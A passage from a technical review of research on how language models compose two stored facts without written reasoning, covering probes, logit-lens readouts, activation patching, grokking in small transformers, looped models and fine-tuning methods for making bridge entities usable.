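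These heads clearly matter for two-hop questions, but the evidence that they carry the bridge entity is weaker than their name suggests. The two-hop term alone gives nearly the same ranking as the full score (a rank correlation of 0.962), so the search may mostly have found heads that help produce the final answer. The comparison with random heads is also partly circular, because Kim and colleagues had already discarded every head whose removal didn't hurt performance. Heads chosen because they matter for one-hop questions would make a tougher comparison.

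They also did not read the bridge entity from these general heads. They used Patchscopes only on a separate group of heads, each important for one language, which had smaller effects when ablated. In one example, Patchscopes produces "Australia" for a Korean question about the capital of the tennis player Rod Laver's country. However, they inserted the hidden state of the whole layer, which includes the output of every other head in that layer and everything that earlier layers had added. A head could pass this test because Australia was readable in its layer, even if the head itself carried something else. A head also needed only one success in several attempts to pass.

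The J-lens study identified heads in Claude more directly, by how strongly and faithfully their weights copy J-lens directions from one position to another. When the researchers removed the top 1% of these heads in the middle layers, 67% of the top 25 J-lens tokens remained at the most affected layers, compared with 86% after removing random heads. The model's most likely next word changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for random heads. The researchers tested how these heads affect the model's reports about its own state, but did not test their role in two-hop questions.

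A researcher could combine the two methods in Llama or Qwen, whose weights are public. They could read "Japan" from the output of one of the general heads, replace only that part with "Mexico", and check whether the answer changes from yen to peso. If it did, we would know what the head carries and that the answer depends on it.

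## Models trained from scratch on known chains of facts

Researchers don't know everything that Llama or Qwen saw in training, so even a clean patching result can't rule out that the model also learned a shortcut. They can avoid this problem by training a small model on invented facts. They choose which facts the model sees and which pairs of facts it sees combined, so it can't have memorised the answer for a pair they held back. They also know the correct bridge entity for every question and can give it a one-token name, which avoids the difficulty with multi-token names like "Martin Scorsese". By saving copies of the model during training, they can check whether a bridge entity becomes readable before or after the model learns to use it.

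### A second hop that forms late

The usual design comes from *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* by Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024). They created 2,000 entities with 20 random facts about each. A fact such as "Anna's teacher is Ben" is given to the model as three tokens (Anna, teacher, Ben), and the model learns to predict the last one. A two-hop question such as (Anna, teacher, employer) asks for Ben's employer.

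During training, 95% of the facts (the combined facts) appeared both on their own and as parts of two-hop questions. The other 5% (the stand-alone facts) appeared only on their own. There were about 274,000 training questions, or 7.2 for every combined fact.

An eight-layer model fitted over 99% of this training data after about 14,000 steps. Until then, its accuracy on new questions about combined facts had not exceeded 9.2%. It rose to almost 100% after about 50 times as many steps, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking. On questions about stand-alone facts, the model's accuracy was still zero after two million steps.

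Wang and colleagues used the logit lens and patching to find out what had changed. The fully trained model handles the two hops in different layers. By layer 5, the hidden state at "teacher" encodes Ben and the state at "employer" encodes the second relation. Later layers combine the two into an answer. At the start of grokking, replacing the state at "teacher" hardly affected the answer, so the model was probably recalling memorized answers to whole questions. The effect grew strongly as grokking went on. But the logit lens showed Ben clearly at that position throughout, even when the model barely used that information.

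The training format explains why a model would represent Ben without using him. The model processes text from left to right, so its hidden state at "teacher" is the same whether the input ends there or continues with "employer". When the input ends there, the correct output is Ben. A model that has learned the single fact must therefore make Ben readable at that position by the last layer, whether or not it uses him to answer two-hop questions.

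Wang and colleagues also suggest why the two-step method eventually replaces memorisation. To memorise everything, the model has to store 40,000 facts and about 274,000 answers. The two-step method needs at most two copies of the facts, or 80,000 items, with one copy in the lower layers for first hops and one in the upper layers for second hops. Training penalises large weights, so it favours the method that stores less. In support of this, grokking was faster with a stronger penalty and with more questions per fact. With 18 questions per fact, the model reached 96.7% on new questions before it had finished fitting the training data, so a long delay isn't inevitable.

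The same account explains the failure on stand-alone facts. Nothing in training pushes the upper layers to store a fact that never served as a second hop. When both facts were stand-alone, the bridge entity was still readable at layer 5, but the layers above did not contain the fact needed next. Results from two variations fit this explanation. When the top four layers shared their weights with the bottom four, the model slowly learned to combine stand-alone facts too. And when the task was to compare two facts, such as two people's ages, an ordinary network could handle stand-alone facts because it looks up both facts in the same layers.

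In another variation, relevant to names like Scorsese's, Wang and colleagues gave each entity a first name and a last name, each shared with about 40 other entities. A linear probe on the layer-5 state predicted the bridge entity's *last* name increasingly well during grokking, and perfectly by the end, so a hidden state can hold later parts of a name in linear form.

### Readable but scattered

In Wang and colleagues' stand-alone test, both facts in each question were stand-alone. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, used almost the same invented world but also tested questions that mix a stand-alone fact with a combined one. They found three phases of training. The last two columns of the table give the share of cases in which the logit lens recovered the bridge entity at layer 5.

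| Phase | New questions the model can answer | Bridge readable, from a combined fact | Bridge readable, from a stand-alone fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Almost none | 92.1% | 67.7% |
| II | Those with two combined facts | 98.8% | 81.3% |
| III | Also those with a stand-alone fact first and a combined fact second | 99.9% | 99.8% |

The model never learned to answer questions whose second hop was a stand-alone fact. Ye and colleagues also kept some combined facts from appearing as second hops in training. The model then failed on new questions that used those facts as second hops, even though it had seen them as first hops.

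To test whether the model could use a readable bridge entity, they patched hidden states from one question into another, much as Khandelwal and Pavlick did with antonyms. For example, they took the state at "teacher" in (Anna, teacher, employer), which should represent Anna's teacher, Ben. They then inserted it at "sister" in (Carl, sister, landlord), at the same layer. The patch succeeded only if the model then named Ben's landlord, whom neither question asks about. In Phase I, it almost never worked at any layer or position. In the later phases, it worked mainly at the first relation in the middle layers.

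So in Phase I a linear readout recovers the bridge entity in 92.1% of cases, and the rest of the network can hardly do anything with it. Ye and colleagues explain this by comparing how the model represents the same bridge entity in different questions. Ben might be Anna's teacher and also Dora's brother. For each bridge entity e, they average the hidden states from all the combined facts that lead to it, which gives a centre μₑ, and compute

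cohesion(e) = average of cos(h, μₑ)

over those same hidden states h. A second score, alignment, uses the same centre but takes the hidden states from stand-alone facts. Both scores are 1 when all the vectors point in the same direction as the centre.

A probe can read an entity from hidden states even when they are scattered. Suppose that a probe detects Ben by a 1 in the first of two coordinates, and that the hidden state is (1, 2) for Anna's question and (1, −2) for Dora's. The probe detects Ben in both, but each state has a cosine of only 0.45 with their centre, (1, 0). If the states move to (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2), the cosine rises to 0.98 while the probe's output stays the same. The probe can ignore the second coordinate, but the upper layers receive the whole vector, so what they learn about Ben's employer from Anna's question will transfer to Dora's more easily if the two vectors are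 alike.

During training, cohesion rose together with accuracy on new questions about combined facts. Alignment started to rise later, together with accuracy on questions that begin with a stand-alone fact. Ye and colleagues conclude that the model can generalise only once its representations of the same entity converge.

This is plausible, but convergence alone isn't enough, because the model also has to learn the next hop. In a larger network with 1.5 billion parameters, cohesion did not rise in step with accuracy, and on three-hop questions it levelled off while accuracy was still climbing. Phase III is the better test, because by then the model has learned the second hop and only the first involves a stand-alone fact. In that phase, alignment and accuracy rose together, and in the larger network they even fluctuated together, but this is still a correlation. A direct test would replace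 a scattered hidden state with the entity's centre and check whether the model then answers correctly. Cohesion also ignores how similar the vectors for different entities are, so it would rise if all hidden states drifted in one direction. The patching results make this explanation unlikely, since patching in a state for Ben produces Ben's landlord and not someone else's.

Ye and colleagues also report that, in Phase II, bridge entities from combined and stand-alone facts do not differ significantly in readability, although the model can use only the combined facts. Their figures support this claim less well. With the logit lens, the difference is 17.5 percentage points. It nearly disappears (99.9% against 98.6%) only when they insert the hidden state into another question and decode it after the remaining layers have processed it, which is not a linear readout. Linear readability therefore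 improved for stand-alone facts as the model learned to use them. The strongest evidence that a bridge entity can be readable when the model cannot use it is the 92.1% in Phase I.

In another run, the combined facts appeared in training only inside two-hop questions, never singly. Early on, the model could still name Anna's teacher when asked, but it lost this ability even as its accuracy on new two-hop questions kept rising. Ye and colleagues infer that the model tends toward a representation that cannot be decoded explicitly. It seems safer to conclude only that the bridge entity no longer lined up with the model's output matrix, because Ye and colleagues did not train a linear probe on this run. Such a probe would probably have found Ben if the hidden states for him had converged on a direction of their own.

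### Four hops, and where a probe has to look

Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, extended the method to four hops and did train linear probes. They wrote their facts and questions in simple English, such as "Who is the instructor of the teacher of Jennifer?" Their larger dataset has 20 relations and 500 people, split into five groups of 100. Each relation links a person to a random member of the next group. A probe for the person at a given hop therefore has 100 possible labels, and random guessing would be right 1% of the time.

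With enough training questions, a 12-layer GPT-2-style model answered nearly all new two-, three- and four-hop questions. The researchers then trained a probe for each hop at every layer and token of the four-hop model, using 2,400 questions for training and another 600 for testing. The probes could consistently read every entity in the chain only at the last token, a space after "Answer:". Accuracy was low at the other tokens from "Jennifer" onwards.

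Although the model answers four-hop questions perfectly, a probe at the name alone, where Hong and colleagues probed, would have missed most of the bridge entities. In Wang and colleagues' model, the bridge entity appears at the first relation. The right position to probe seems to depend partly on the question's word order. Yao and colleagues' questions put the relations before the name, so no token before the name could have held a bridge entity.

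To test causation, they patched the last token's hidden state, one layer at a time, with the state from a question that had a different entity at one hop and the same entities at the others. Changing the first entity reduced the probability of the correct answer most in layer 1. The second entity mattered mainly in layers 2 and 3, and the later ones mattered in deeper layers. This patching result is the clearest sign that the model takes the hops in order, since the probes could still detect an early entity long after the model had finished using it. The test is less specific than Ye and colleagues' because it measures how much the probability of the correct answer falls, not whether the model switches to the answer that the new entity implies.

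The training data needed rose steeply with each additional hop. The table shows the smallest training set tested that gave at least 80% accuracy.

| Hops | Possible questions | Training questions needed | Share of possible questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 50% |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 25% |
| 4 | 16,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 12.5% |

With half as many four-hop questions, accuracy was only 6.3%. Yao and colleagues describe the growth as exponential, though three points can't establish that. When they allowed only one relation at each of the first two hops, 20,000 questions were enough for the model to learn four-hop chains, so the growth probably comes more from the number of possible combinations of relations than from the number of steps. Training the model on two-hop questions first, then three-hop ones, also reduced the number of four-hop questions it needed to 100,000.

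Longer chains also need more layers. In a smaller version of the task, a two-layer model got 31% of two-hop questions right and a three-layer model got 96%, while four-hop questions needed four layers to reach 83% and five to reach 95%. Yao and colleagues add a proof that, if attention doesn't depend on the starting entity, some sets of relations require a number of layers

L ≥ k / (8pdH)

for k hops, where p is the numerical precision in bits, d the length of the hidden state and H the number of attention heads per layer. The bound shows that depth must eventually grow with k, but it has no force at realistic sizes. For their own model at 16-bit precision, 8pdH is about 1.2 million, so the formula would demand a second layer only for chains of more than a million hops. The experiment with shallow models is much better evidence.

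### Networks that reuse their layers

Wang and colleagues' experiment with shared weights suggests another design, in which a network runs the same few layers several times, each pass being called a loop. A fact available for the first hop is then available for every later hop. Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) trained such networks from scratch in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*. Their looped models learned to combine facts where ordinary transformers struggled. With more loops, the models could also answer questions that required longer chains than any they had trained on, although too many loops made their predictions worse.

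In *When Do Stored Facts Become Available in Looped Transformers?*, Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026) probed two of these models. Both repeat a block of four layers and were trained on chains in which only the final answer counted towards the loss. One always ran six loops in training, on chains of up to 13 hops. The other ran a random number of loops between two and eight, on chains of up to 22 hops. The researchers trained linear probes to read the intermediate entities at hops 1 to 15 after every layer of every loop.

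Each additional loop made the next few entities readable in the order of the chain, unlike the layer-order inversion that Liu and colleagues reported for Llama 3. The longest chain the model could answer grew in similar steps, by two or three hops per loop in the six-loop model. In that model, earlier entities stayed readable after later ones appeared, but in the other model they faded. An entity that a probe finds late in the computation may therefore be left over from a step the model has already completed.

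Massoli and colleagues then changed the hidden states in the six-loop model, using ten-hop chains. They located the furthest entity that the model had reached and took a second chain with a different starting entity but the same remaining relations. They transferred only the part of the hidden state that the probe reads:

h′ = h + P(h_donor − h)

Here P keeps only the 199 directions (out of 768) that the probe uses to tell entities apart. After patches at loops 2 to 5, the model gave the second chain's answer in 79–97% of cases. Transferring an equally large change along 199 random directions produced that answer in 10–21% of cases.

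They also tried donors that reach the *same* entity by a different route. The answer stayed the same in over 99.5% of cases when they replaced the probe's part of the hidden state, and in over 98% when they replaced the entire state. Any remaining trace of the route in the hidden state therefore makes almost no difference to the later steps, which is close to a causal version of Ye and colleagues' convergence. All the patches used one trained model, so it would be good to see the result repeated in others.

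The readout method mattered here too. Massoli and colleagues stopped the model after each loop and looked at its own top output at the end of the prompt. Earlier entities in the chain appeared there in at most 6.7% of cases, except in the variable-loop model, where the entity just before the answer appeared in up to 42.5%. The successful probes differ from this readout in both training and position, so the comparison doesn't show which difference matters more.

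In a separate experiment on single facts, the same researchers trained looped models on invented biographies of up to 100,000 people and fitted a tuned lens at each loop. When the training penalty applied only to the last loop, the facts took between 2.0 and 6.8 loops to become almost as readable as they ever got. When it applied to every loop and each loop had its own readout, one loop was enough in all eight models they tried. The depth at which a fact first becomes readable therefore depends on how the model was trained, and is a poor guide to how many steps the model takes to retrieve it.

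This experiment also has a control that is hard to arrange with real text. The researchers trained the lens on one group of people, then tested it on a second group that was only in the model's training data and a third that was in neither training set. The lens worked nearly as well on the second group as on the first, but did worse than uniform guessing on the third. Its training data had no facts about the second group, so those facts must have come from the model.

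### Reasoning in vectors instead of words

Some models get extra steps without writing any text. They produce a fixed number of vectors between the question and the answer, and training pushes these vectors to have the same internal effect as written reasoning. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, studied a small model of this type with six such vectors. Its task was to start from s₁ = x₁ and compute

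sₜ = sₜ₋₁ · xₜ + 1 (mod 50)

where "mod 50" means keeping only the remainder after division by 50. The prompt supplies every x, so the task tests calculation and not recall.

On two-hop problems, linear probes could read the intermediate value s₂ at all six vectors with near certainty. When Liang and Pan let the model use only one vector at a time, any of the first four was enough to recover most of its accuracy, but neither of the last two was. The model therefore seemed to make little use of s₂ in the last two vectors, even though it was readable there.

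On three-hop problems, both intermediate values were readable. With four or more hops, only the last one or two were. The unreadable early values can reflect a sensible simplification, because the model may not need to compute them exactly. If s is 3 or 8 and the next x is 10, the result is 31 either way, because 81 leaves a remainder of 31 when divided by 50. Many multiplications mod 50 lose information like this, so a model can reach the answer with only partial information about the early values. When the modulus is prime, only multiplying by zero loses information. Accuracy fell in this version of the task, and the intermediate values became harder to read or disappeared, so unreadable early values here can reflect a failure to do the steps.

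### What carries over to pretrained models

These studies show most convincingly that a bridge entity can be linearly readable while the model answers from memory, and that a model can answer four-hop questions perfectly while probes at most positions find little. Neither result depends on the facts being invented. Pretraining may also lead a model to represent a bridge entity it doesn't need for the answer, since the entity's name may come up later in the text.

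These studies can't show how often pretrained models take the steps in order, because their random, invented facts rule out the educated guesses and partial shortcuts that a pretrained model can use. Nothing about Anna narrows down her teacher's employer, so going through Ben is practically the only way to answer a new question.

The training is also very different. Judging from Wang and colleagues' figures, their main model went through its data roughly a thousand times before it could combine facts reliably, while a language model sees most of its training text far less often. Ye and colleagues found that the third phase appeared when 80% of the facts were combined ones, but not when 50% or 30% were. They argue that web text resembles their setting because most entities appear in many connected contexts, but they don't measure this. They describe their findings as preliminary guidance for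 large models.

Model size and pretraining made less difference than one might expect within the range researchers have tested. When Yao and colleagues started from pretrained GPT-2 instead of random weights, the model still needed 200,000 questions to learn three hops and 2,000,000 to learn four. Versions with up to 770 million parameters needed about as much data as the small one. But all of these models are small by current standards, and GPT-2's pretraining data contained nothing about the invented people.

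A fact has to appear as a second hop in training before the model can use it as one. This is the result most likely to matter for large models. An ordinary transformer of any size has different weights in its upper and lower layers, so the same obstacle could arise. Pretrained models do combine some facts whose endpoints never appeared together, as Yang and colleagues showed with OLMo 7B, so web text must present at least some facts as second hops. It is hard to tell which ones, because a sentence like "the director of *Cape Fear* was born in 1942" uses Scorsese's birth year as a second hop without naming him.

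## Facts a model knows but fails to combine

Fine-tuning, which is further training on a small dataset, lets researchers add new facts to a model and control how those facts appear. Nobody can check how web text presented every fact that a pretrained model already knows. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) used fine-tuning in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* to add invented facts such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing".

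They made 693 chains of this kind. For 450 of them, the training data included the two-hop question as well as the single facts, so that the models could learn to combine facts. For the other 243, it included only the single facts, each in 30 wordings and in separate documents. The researchers then asked the models two-hop questions about these 243 chains, such as "In which city was Russ's spouse born?"

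Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o all learned the individual facts and did well on the test questions when they could write down the spouse first. When they had to answer immediately, all four scored at chance. The two open models gave the right city about the same probability as the answer to a random other question. The first version of the paper, from November 2024, called this failure "the two-hop curse", a name that is still used.

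None of the facts in the 243 test chains had appeared in a two-hop question during training. Wang and colleagues' small transformer, trained from scratch, also never learned to combine such facts.

Balesni and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to store the facts in a usable order, since a model can't use Hay to find Showing if it looks up birthplaces before it has identified Hay. They trained the first facts into the lower layers of Llama 3 8B and the second facts into higher ones, but accuracy stayed at chance. They had good reason to doubt that order was the whole problem, because facts stored at random depths would be in the right order about half the time. So the late first hop that back-patching pointed to in older models can't be the only cause here.

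The second remedy was a training penalty at layer 10, which pushed the hidden state at the end of the description either to show "Hay" in the logit lens or to resemble Hay's input vector. The penalty fell to zero on the training questions, but on the test questions the readability of the bridge entity stayed at about chance level. We therefore can't tell from this experiment whether a readable bridge would have helped.

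### Reasoning or association

The models did better when the two facts appeared together. When each training document stated that Russ is married to Hay and then that Hay was born in Showing, Llama 3 8B could answer some of the two-hop questions without written reasoning. Balesni and colleagues count this as successful composition, but concede that such training makes "Russ" directly predictive of "Showing" because one follows the other in the same text. The model could answer by learning that association, without using Hay as an intermediate step.

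In their other test of facts that appear together, they did no fine-tuning and put the two facts in the prompt along with those of ten other chains, in random order. Llama 3 8B again answered some questions correctly. This result is harder to dismiss, because the model had no chance to learn an association between Russ and Showing in advance and presumably linked them through Hay. However, finding two facts in a prompt is a different task from recalling them from memory.

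The best evidence that a model can combine separately learned facts comes from mixing invented facts with real ones. Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B invented facts, such as that a fictional person's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked two-hop questions, such as who created that person's favourite language. No training text could have linked the fictional person to Scala's creator. Across 17 sets of about 20 facts, the model recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, and answered about 20% of the two-hop questions.

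Some of that 20% is guesswork. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) reran a version of this test, and Llama 3 8B scored 8% before it had learned anything about the fictional people and 17% afterwards. The gain is still clear, but the model could reach close to half of its final score without the new facts. The result also covers only chains in which the new fact comes first, so it doesn't show that a model can use a new fact as the second hop, where the models trained from scratch failed.

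### Stating a fact and using it

Balesni and colleagues suggest that models fail to combine the facts because the bridge entity plays a different role in each. A model learning that Russ's spouse is Hay is trained to output "Hay", but when it learns where Hay was born, "Hay" is an input. A hidden state that helps the model output the name may be no use for looking up a fact about the person.

Shi tested this idea by changing facts about real entities. For example, after fine-tuning on the claim that gelato comes from Portugal, Qwen2.5 7B still answered "Rome" when asked for the capital of the country where gelato originated. The main test has 213 such questions from the *MQuAKE* data, each combining a new first fact with a second fact that the model should already know. Three models of 7–8 billion parameters could repeat 97–100% of the new facts, but each correctly answered only 30% of the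 two-hop questions, down from 51–54% with the original facts.

Shi compared two hidden states to see what information was available to the second hop. The first comes from the end of the description in the question ("the country where gelato originated"). The second comes from the original model, at the last token of the new entity's name in a neutral sentence, "This is about Portugal". If the description leads the model to Portugal in a form that the second hop can use as input, the two states should be similar.

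In Qwen2.5 7B, fine-tuning hardly moved the description's hidden state toward the new entity. At layer 24 of 28, it was closer to the new entity than to the old one in 23% of questions before the edit and 38% after. The 23% roughly indicates the noise in this measure, since the model had not yet learned the new facts. So the model could state the new fact, but in most questions the second hop still received something more like the old entity. This doesn't explain every failure, because in 25–56% of their wrong answers, fine-tuned models gave the new entity itself, such as "England" when asked for the head of state of the country where a band originated.

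Shi then repaired the bridge directly in the fine-tuned models by replacing only the description's hidden state at one layer with the state for the new entity's name. This raised Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy on the 213 questions, written as sentences to complete, from 21–28% to 54–55%, depending on how the model had learned the new facts. With the same repair, Llama 3 8B reached 35–45% and Qwen3 8B reached 45–51%. Inserting the state for the old entity or an unrelated one gave at most 20%.

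This is strong evidence that the bridge's hidden state causes many of the failures. Shi also concludes that the second hop is intact after fine-tuning, but the same replacement gave 68% in the original Qwen2.5 7B, about 13 points more than in the fine-tuned versions. Fine-tuning may have damaged some second-hop facts, or other tokens may still have carried the old entity. The inserted state also comes from a prompt that names Portugal, so the repair is close to giving the model the first answer. The result shows that the second hop can work from such a state, but not that it always needs one.

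### Writing facts in a usable form

The repair suggests a way to train the model, which Shi calls LEGIBLE. It adds a penalty to ordinary fine-tuning:

L_read = ‖h(description) − e(new entity)‖² / ‖e(new entity)‖²

Here h is the hidden state at the end of a description such as "gelato's country of origin", and e is the original model's hidden state at the end of the new entity's name in the neutral sentence. Both come from the last layer at which the second hop still uses the bridge, which is layer 24 in Qwen2.5 7B. A similar penalty keeps the hidden states for descriptions of other subjects close to their original values, so that teaching the model that gelato comes from Portugal doesn't also teach it that pizza does. The training data contains no two-hop questions.

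The table compares LEGIBLE with ordinary fine-tuning and with CaKE, an earlier method that adds practice reasoning written by another language model.

| Two-hop questions answered correctly | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original facts, before fine-tuning | 54% | 51% | 52% |
| New facts, ordinary fine-tuning | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| New facts, CaKE | 27% | 34% | 31% |
| New facts, LEGIBLE | 71% | 62% | 63% |

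The models combined facts learned with LEGIBLE more often than they had combined their original ones. The scoring is lenient and accepts the right answer anywhere in a short output, but the result also holds under a stricter rule that rejects outputs naming the bridge or the old answer. Under that rule, Qwen2.5 7B scores 50% with LEGIBLE and 35% with its original facts. About three-quarters of the test questions contained none of the training phrases word for word, and accuracy on those was about the same, so the model did not simply learn the phrases.

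The penalty's effect depends heavily on its target. The successful version pulls the hidden state towards one that the model produces after several layers of processing the country's name. When Shi kept everything else the same but used the vector that makes the model output "Portugal" as the target, accuracy was only 22–23% across the three models. With Portugal's input vector, the raw vector for the word, it was only 25–27%.

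LEGIBLE also helped with the fictional people. On this test, Llama 3 8B scored 17% with ordinary fine-tuning and 49% with LEGIBLE, compared with 67% when the question named the real entity. Retraining Qwen2.5 7B with LEGIBLE on facts it already knew raised its accuracy from 75% to 89% on new two-hop questions for which it knew both facts, while ordinary fine-tuning on the same text lowered it to 57%.

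These results come from a single-author preprint on models with up to 14 billion parameters, and most of the tests changed one fact or one short chain at a time. LEGIBLE also trains the model to treat a description almost like a name. This is an effective way to make facts combine, but pretrained models may combine them in other ways.

### Three other accounts of the missing link

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (August 2026) trains eight-layer models from scratch on the type of data Wang and colleagues used, and locates the mismatch in the upper layers. When the model recalls a single fact, such as Ben's employer, it identifies the employer by layer 5, and a linear map predicts the final hidden state from the layer-5 state almost perfectly. The upper layers therefore only have to turn an answer into output. In a two-hop question, the upper layers have to look up a fact about Ben, which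 training on single facts never teaches them to do.

To test this, the researchers gave the upper layers extra training on the stand-alone facts, presented as hidden states instead of tokens. Accuracy on two-hop questions that ended in those facts improved substantially. A model that ran the same four layers twice did even better, without the extra training. It correctly answered 97% of questions in which only the second fact was stand-alone and 84% in which both were. On natural-language questions built from Wikidata, the figures were 79% and 66%.

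In the looped model, the bridge entity's layer-5 state resembled the state its own token produces in layer 1, with a cosine similarity of 0.81. The ordinary model's similarity was about zero, yet it still answered new two-hop questions perfectly when both facts had appeared in other combinations. So the bridge state doesn't have to resemble an input if the upper layers have learned to use another form. The resemblance matters most for facts that the model has never had to use as second hops.

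Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, trained models only on single facts and on repeating each bridge entity (given "Ben", output "Ben"). In the simplest setting, with one first relation per person, the models answered two-hop questions with near-perfect accuracy. Models trained without the repetition task failed.

Lin and colleagues show that the model may be doing this without taking two steps, so it may not have overcome the two-hop curse. They analysed a one-layer model in which each token adds a fixed score to every possible output. Learning to repeat Ben's name and to name his employer, Acme, gives "Ben" high scores for both "Ben" and "Acme". Learning that Anna's teacher is Ben gives "Anna" a high score for "Ben". Training favours solutions in which tokens share patterns of scores, so "Anna" also picks up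 a higher score for "Acme". When the question ends in "employer", that word adds more to the scores of employers than to those of people, so "Acme" gets the highest total without the model first identifying Ben.

Accuracy fell steadily as the researchers raised the number of first relations from one to nine, both in this one-layer model and in GPT-2-style networks. This decline is expected if the models rely on a direct link, because with more first relations each person has several possible answers. The result also strengthens the case for association in Balesni and colleagues' same-document test, since a direct link can form even when the two facts never appear together.

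The evidence from pretrained models is less convincing. After fine-tuning on single facts, they gave the right city a higher probability even when the prompt left out the word "author", as in "the novel was born in the city of". Lin and colleagues interpret this as evidence of a direct link between the novel and the city, but a model could easily infer the missing author.

The third account measures how much a model has to store. In *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025) trained models with 250,000 to 15 million parameters on invented people, each with 17 relations to other people. If there are 1,000 people, naming one takes log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, so storing all 17,000 relations once takes about 170,000 bits. A model that needs one copy for first hops and another for second hops must store about 340,000 bits. If a model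 instead memorises the answer to every two-hop question separately, it must store about 2.9 million bits, 17 times as much as a single copy.

Earlier research had found that transformers store up to about 2 bits per parameter. Given that capacity, the models' performance on two-hop questions fitted storing two copies of each fact much better than storing one copy or full memorisation. When the models wrote out the bridge entity, the results suggested that they stored one copy of each fact. This makes sense because a model that has written "Ben" can look him up with the same layers it uses for any other name.

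The yardstick is approximate, since the researchers' own models stored only about 1.6 bits per parameter on single facts, a fifth less than it predicts. The researchers don't consider the result conclusive. But that gap is small compared with the factor of two between storing facts once and storing them twice, and the models' successes and failures on new questions also matched the two-copy account. These results come from very small models and text built from fixed templates, so they don't show that large models keep two copies of what they learn from the web.

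### When the bridge is right but in the wrong form

All three accounts leave open whether the form of the bridge alone can determine the outcome. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, tested this with small looped models and two separate groups of 500 invented entities. The models learned single facts about both groups but saw two-hop sentences about only the first. When tested on two-hop questions about the second group, neither a standard transformer nor an ordinary looped model answered more than 1.2% correctly.

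Zhang and Chen therefore built models that convert the first loop's result back into the form of an input. If q(v) is the probability that the model gives to token v and W_v is that token's input vector, the second loop receives

φ = Σ q(v) W_v

When the model gives Ben nearly all the probability, φ is nearly Ben's input vector. Two of the three versions of this design answered almost all the test questions when trained only on the answers.

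The researchers then took one of the two successful versions and passed on the hidden state rescaled but not converted. The model still predicted the right bridge entity for at least 99.9% of the test questions, but it answered no more than 3% of them correctly. It answered 92–94% of new questions correctly when they were about the first group, whose entities had served as bridges in training. The second loop had learned to use hidden states for those entities but not for the others.

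Language models learn to predict every token, not just answers, which caused another problem. In a sentence that begins "Anna's teacher's", the next word is a relation such as "employer", so training pushes the hidden state there to predict relations rather than Ben, the bridge. One version of the model relied on that state to identify the bridge, and it scored zero when trained on every token. Removing the relation word as a training target in the two-hop sentences raised its peak accuracy to 93%, but accuracy later fell to 6%.

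The best-performing version's accuracy peaked at an average of 78% and fell to 49% by the end of training. Even then, the model usually found the right bridge entity and always recalled the single facts. Inserting the correct bridge raised accuracy by at most 18 points, so most of the decline came from the second hop. Zhang and Chen don't know why accuracy declines. Their models have only a few million parameters and learned one sentence format, so it is unclear whether the same happens in large language models.

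Some models do poorly even when the prompt contains all the facts, so storage can't explain every failure. On the birth-year question in *Physics of Language Models*, nearly all the models scored within five points of guessing. They were almost perfect when the prompt stated the person's birth year directly, so the extra step was the problem. The 8-billion-parameter transformers did better, scoring about 50% compared with 33.3% for guessing, but most of this advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text separated the facts.

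These were base models without instruction tuning. In Balesni and colleagues' test, the Llama 3 8B model that combined facts from its prompt was instruction-tuned and had been trained on far more text, and either difference could explain its success. The paper recommends adding multi-hop examples early in pretraining but didn't test this in its large training runs.

### What a probe can find when composition fails

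The logit lens can detect a bridge entity represented in the form of an answer, but the model may represent it in another form. Shi tested 1,302 facts about who wrote a given work, all of which Qwen2.5 7B could recall. At the point where the model states the author, the logit lens ranked the name in its top ten for 78% of the facts. At the end of a description of the author inside a question, the figure was at most 0.1% at any layer from 8 to 26. Yet the same model correctly combined about half of its original facts in the *MQuAKE* test. If it combines facts about authors at a similar rate, the logit lens misses nearly all the bridge entities that the model uses at that position.

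This doesn't mean that the bridge entity is unreadable by linear methods. Shi's comparison of distances is itself close to a linear probe. If a is the hidden state for the new entity's name and b is the one for the old entity's, then

‖h − a‖² − ‖h − b‖² = −2(a − b) · h + ‖a‖² − ‖b‖²

The right-hand side is a weighted sum of the coordinates of h plus a constant. (Shi also divides each distance by the squared length of its target, which makes little difference if a and b are about equally long.) The weights come from how the model represents names it has just read, not from its output matrix.

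This readout predicts success fairly well. In models trained by three methods that don't use Shi's target, accuracy was 36–45% when the bridge looked like the new entity in most of the relevant layers and 14–24% when it didn't.

If a model fails to combine two facts, a probe that finds no bridge entity may be right that there is none. On Balesni and colleagues' test questions, the bridge entity stayed unreadable even after training meant to make it appear, and the models answered at chance. Such cases shouldn't count towards a probe's miss rate.

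Johnston and colleagues found that supervised probes could not recover the bridge entity even in models that answered new two-hop questions in the pattern expected from two lookups. The probes seem to have missed an entity that the models did represent. The models are unlikely to have linked each person directly to the answers, because each person had 17 first relations and hundreds of possible two-hop questions.

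For Khandelwal and Pavlick's film task, the hidden state at the end of "This is about Martin Scorsese" would be a better target than the first token of his name, because it comes after the whole name and is in a form that a second hop can use.
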